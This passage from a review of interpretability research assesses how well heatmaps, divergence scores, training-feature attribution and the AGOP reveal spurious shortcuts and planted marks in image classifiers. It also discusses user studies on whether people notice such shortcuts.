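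One of the five methods in the experiment was LRP, with the settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used on the horse photographs with a copyright tag, so a bright tag on such a heatmap is weak evidence by itself. Their conclusion about the Fisher vector classifier still holds because they also removed the tag from horse photographs and added it to a photograph of a car, and the classifier's answers changed.

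He, Chen and colleagues (2023) report a more encouraging result in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*. They trained a network to respond to a planted trigger, saved it at regular intervals, and made heatmaps with each saved version. They then correlated the network's confidence in the trigger's class with the share of the trigger that the brightest 10% of pixels covered. In one example, the correlation was 0.979 for the plain gradient and 0.607 for LIME. A heatmap that always highlighted the trigger couldn't produce such a correlation, so the gradient was evidently tracking what the network had learned. But correlation doesn't measure the size of a change. Coverage that rose only from 30% to 35% could still have a correlation of 0.979.

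### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study included 200 participants, who judged dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as before. About a quarter were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the field. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. The median ratings were:

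| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the spurious model when warned, and no group rejected it without a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when people don't know what to look for.

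The table supports a slightly milder reading. People without an explanation gave the spurious model a 4, and people with SmoothGrad gave it a 3, a difference the researchers mark as statistically significant. The heatmaps raised some doubt, but not enough for a rejection. This could be useful to a company that investigates every doubtful model. The influential training images didn't help even in this way, because the ratings were 3 whether the model was sound or not.

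Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had found a more encouraging result by asking people a different question. Their participants studied photographs together with a model's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then had to predict the model's answers on new photographs without heatmaps. One model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another task used ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had got wrong. The study had 1,150 participants in all. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last of three sessions:

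| Heatmap during practice | Husky or wolf | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 58.8 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 61.4 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 54.1 |

The unrelated map, which marks parts of a photograph that tend to catch the eye, is a good control. It didn't help, so the improvement on huskies and wolves came from information about the model. People can evidently learn a background rule from heatmaps.

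This is compatible with the ratings in the Adebayo studies. Predicting answers makes people search for a rule, while rating a model lets them stop after looking at a few correct answers. The participants also didn't have to decide whether snow was a legitimate reason to answer "wolf". Snow is large and easy to name, unlike whatever caused the mistakes on ImageNet, where the heatmaps made little difference or did harm. Colin and colleagues also describe a user study with synthetic images in which neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped people identify the features behind a model's bias.

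*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates the husky experiment with the same number of participants, so it is not an independent replication. No newer user study covered here overturns the 2022 ratings.

Even when a heatmap is perfectly accurate, its reader must judge which of the highlighted features are spurious. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detect a respiratory infection in chest X-rays. Their heatmaps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the letters that mark the left and right sides, the image edges and the outline of the heart. The highlighting did not distinguish symptoms from letters. A radiologist would dismiss the letters at once, but the outline of the heart is harder to judge because it is real anatomy and depends partly on the patient's position. The paper suggests looking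 for a hospital ward that X-rays everyone in the same position, which would break the link between position and diagnosis, but only someone who already suspected position would think of doing this.

Software could suggest some of the shortcuts to test. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent uses a set of tools to run experiments on a classifier. It is instructed to list possible biases, including settings, lighting and spurious features, test each one, and revise the list based on the classifier's confidence scores. This replaces the search for an unknown shortcut with a series of tests for known ones, which is the easier problem in the 2022 study. The agent can still miss a shortcut that it doesn't list.

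### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly to the 2022 study, arguing that SSIM is a poor basis for its conclusions. They tested this with made-up heatmaps for a network that relies on a planted stripe. An ideal heatmap, which highlights only the stripe, scored 1.000 for known-signal detection, and random noise scored 0.965. The two differed by less than 0.01 on the cause-for-concern and false-alarm measures.

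This seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, who found an SSIM of almost zero for two random images. The definition of SSIM suggests a possible explanation. For two patches with the same average brightness, it reduces to

SSIM = (2σₓᵧ + c) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + c)

where σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances of the patches, σₓᵧ is their covariance, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For images with values from 0 to 1, c is usually 0.0009. Take two unrelated patches, so that σₓᵧ = 0. If each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the SSIM is 0.0009/0.0209, or about 0.04. If both are ten times fainter, it is 0.0009/0.0011, or about 0.82. Unrelated heatmaps can therefore look similar to this measure simply because they are faint, and the results depend on how the researchers scale them.

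The 2020 study also shows that heatmaps can have a similar structure even when their pixel rankings are almost uncorrelated. For pictures of clothes, gradient heatmaps from a network trained on clothes and one trained on handwritten digits had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was 0.001.

Instead of using SSIM, Cardozo and colleagues trained a second classifier to judge the heatmaps. For each type of planted mark, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The second classifier learned from the heatmaps of 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind a heatmap came from. They then tested it on heatmaps of new images from the other 60 networks. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance.

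They ran this on dSprites, a collection of flat shapes, and 3dshapes, a collection of rendered solid ones. The marks were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. For heatmaps made with Integrated Gradients, the scores were:

| Mark | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unmarked images of other classes | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unmarked images of other classes |
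|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.799 | 0.590 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.689 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Noise | 0.717 | 0.610 | 0.987 | 0.984 |

The most surprising results are in the columns for images that have no mark and don't belong to the class the mark predicts. A person sees nothing wrong in their heatmaps, but on 3dshapes the second classifier identified almost perfectly which networks relied on the mark. Adebayo and colleagues' engineer would have the information she needs but wouldn't be able to see it.

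The second classifier learned from 140 networks whose reliance on this particular mark was already known. The mark is called "unknown" only because it may be missing from the picture. An engineer who has one finished network and doesn't know about the tag can't assemble such a training set, and a classifier trained on stripes might not recognise reliance on tags.

The scores may also measure something other than reliance. Cardozo and colleagues trained one set of networks on marked data and the other on clean data, so the second classifier might have learned to recognise networks trained on marked data, whether or not they used the mark to predict the label. Using balanced networks like those of Clark and colleagues as the normal set would test this. If the score stayed near 1.00 when the normal networks had also been trained on marked data, reliance would be the better explanation.

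### A mistake whose cause is in the training images

A missing mark can also cause a mistake. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep but not of cows. The network then often labelled sheep without the square as cows. For one of these mistakes, a Grad-CAM heatmap highlighted the sheep, but it could hardly have shown the cause, which was the missing square.

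Their method looks for the cause in the training images instead. It starts with the loss L, which measures the network's error on one image, and computes how L would change with each weight. For a test image t and a training image x, the influence score is

S(x, t) = cosine of the angle between ∇L(x) and ∇L(t)

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. If S is positive, a small training step that reduces the error on x also tends to reduce the error on t. If it is negative, the step tends to increase it. The method then takes the gradient of S with respect to the pixels of x, which gives a heatmap of the training image. It shows which pixels of that image most affect its influence on the prediction for t.

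For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square. The choice of images is not very informative, because the researchers had put the square on the training photographs of sheep in general. The highlighted square is the useful evidence, but a gradient heatmap might highlight a red square just because it is conspicuous, as happened with the watermark.

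A follow-up experiment partly addresses this. Bacha and George put a coloured patch on between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs, then added it to test images of ships. As the share of patched dogs rose, the network mistook more of the ships for dogs, and more of the brightest pixels in the training heatmaps fell inside the patch. However, the heatmap result would occur to some extent even if the heatmaps highlighted every patch, because more of the training images had one. Putting the same number of patches on images from randomly chosen classes would be a better control. The test ships also had the patch, so the follow-up doesn't repeat the case in which only the training images contain the cause.

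There is better evidence that the method finds pixels that matter. The researchers kept only the most influential 10% of pixels in a training image, filled in the rest with the average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. This lowered the loss on the matching test image by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%.

An engineer who has the training images and an example of a mistake could therefore find a shortcut that no heatmap of the test image can show. She could not start without a mistake by the network, and the same is true of the concept ranking of Vitry and colleagues.

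### How far the results apply to the AGOP

None of these studies tested the AGOP. The closest method they tested is the plain gradient, since squaring gradient heatmaps and averaging them over a data set gives the AGOP's diagonal. Some of the findings should carry over to the AGOP, but others depend on details it doesn't share.

Clark and colleagues' heatmaps depended partly on how the computer encodes brightness. When they stored bright pixels as low numbers and dark ones as high numbers, two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, gave the watermark less importance than before instead of more. The AGOP has no such dependence if the classifier computes the same function. Let the original classifier be f(x) and the inverted image be x′ = 1 − x. The equivalent classifier for inverted images is g(x′) = f(1 − x′), so

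∇g(x′) = −∇f(x)

The two minus signs cancel in the outer product, and the AGOP stays the same.

The feature matrix can still produce false alarms. In the 2022 study, the plain gradient highlighted the tag in normal networks too, and averaging may not remove the problem, because squared rates don't cancel. In aligned images, false alarms at edges that move from picture to picture would blur into an even grey, but a meaningless tag that stayed in one corner could remain visible.

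A fully connected network may do better. In the first-step calculation used for the planted stars, a mark on 80% of 500 dogs and 20% of 500 cats adds 400 − 100 = 300 to the sum for its pixels, while a mark on half of each class adds 250 − 250 = 0. So, at least early in training, only the shortcut should gain extra weight. Later, the network may learn to use the watermarked area to correct for whatever the watermark covers. The AGOP would then correctly show sensitivity there, even though the watermark is not a shortcut.

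The AGOP may also do better when none of the available images has the mark. Suppose r is the brightness of a tag, with r = 0 in every image the auditor has, and v is the legitimate evidence. For a network that computes

f = v + 3r

the gradient for r is 3 even though the tag is missing, so the diagonal entry is 9. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives r no importance, because it multiplies by the pixel's value. But if the network responds to the tag only above a threshold, like the rare-logo classifier, the gradient at r = 0 is zero and only the first-layer NFM shows the tag. The networks in the 2022 study were convolutional, so they offer no test of that map.

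Blur would probably defeat the diagonal map entirely. Take two neighbouring pixels with brightness a and b, and suppose that the network measures sharpness as (a − b)². The gradient is (2(a − b), −2(a − b)), and its outer product is

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 4(a − b)² | −4(a − b)² |
| **b** | −4(a − b)² | 4(a − b)² |

The diagonal shows two equally bright pixels, as it would for a network that added them. Only the negative off-diagonal entries show that the network responds to the contrast between them. A sound network that detects edges would have similar entries, so even the full matrix might not reveal that this network relies on blur. In a strongly blurred image, a and b are nearly equal, so all four entries are close to zero.

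The user-study results should apply with little change. An auditor reads one AGOP map instead of hundreds of heatmaps, so she is less likely to give up before she sees evidence of a shortcut. But she may still hesitate to reject a model based on a map, as many participants in both Adebayo studies did.

A direct test would take fairly few resources. Researchers could train fully connected networks on three sets of aligned portraits: one in which a small mark in one corner predicts the label, one in which the mark appears at random, and one without the mark. They could then compute the AGOP on unmarked portraits, check whether the corner is brighter in the maps for the first set than in those for the other two, and show the maps to people who have not heard about the mark.
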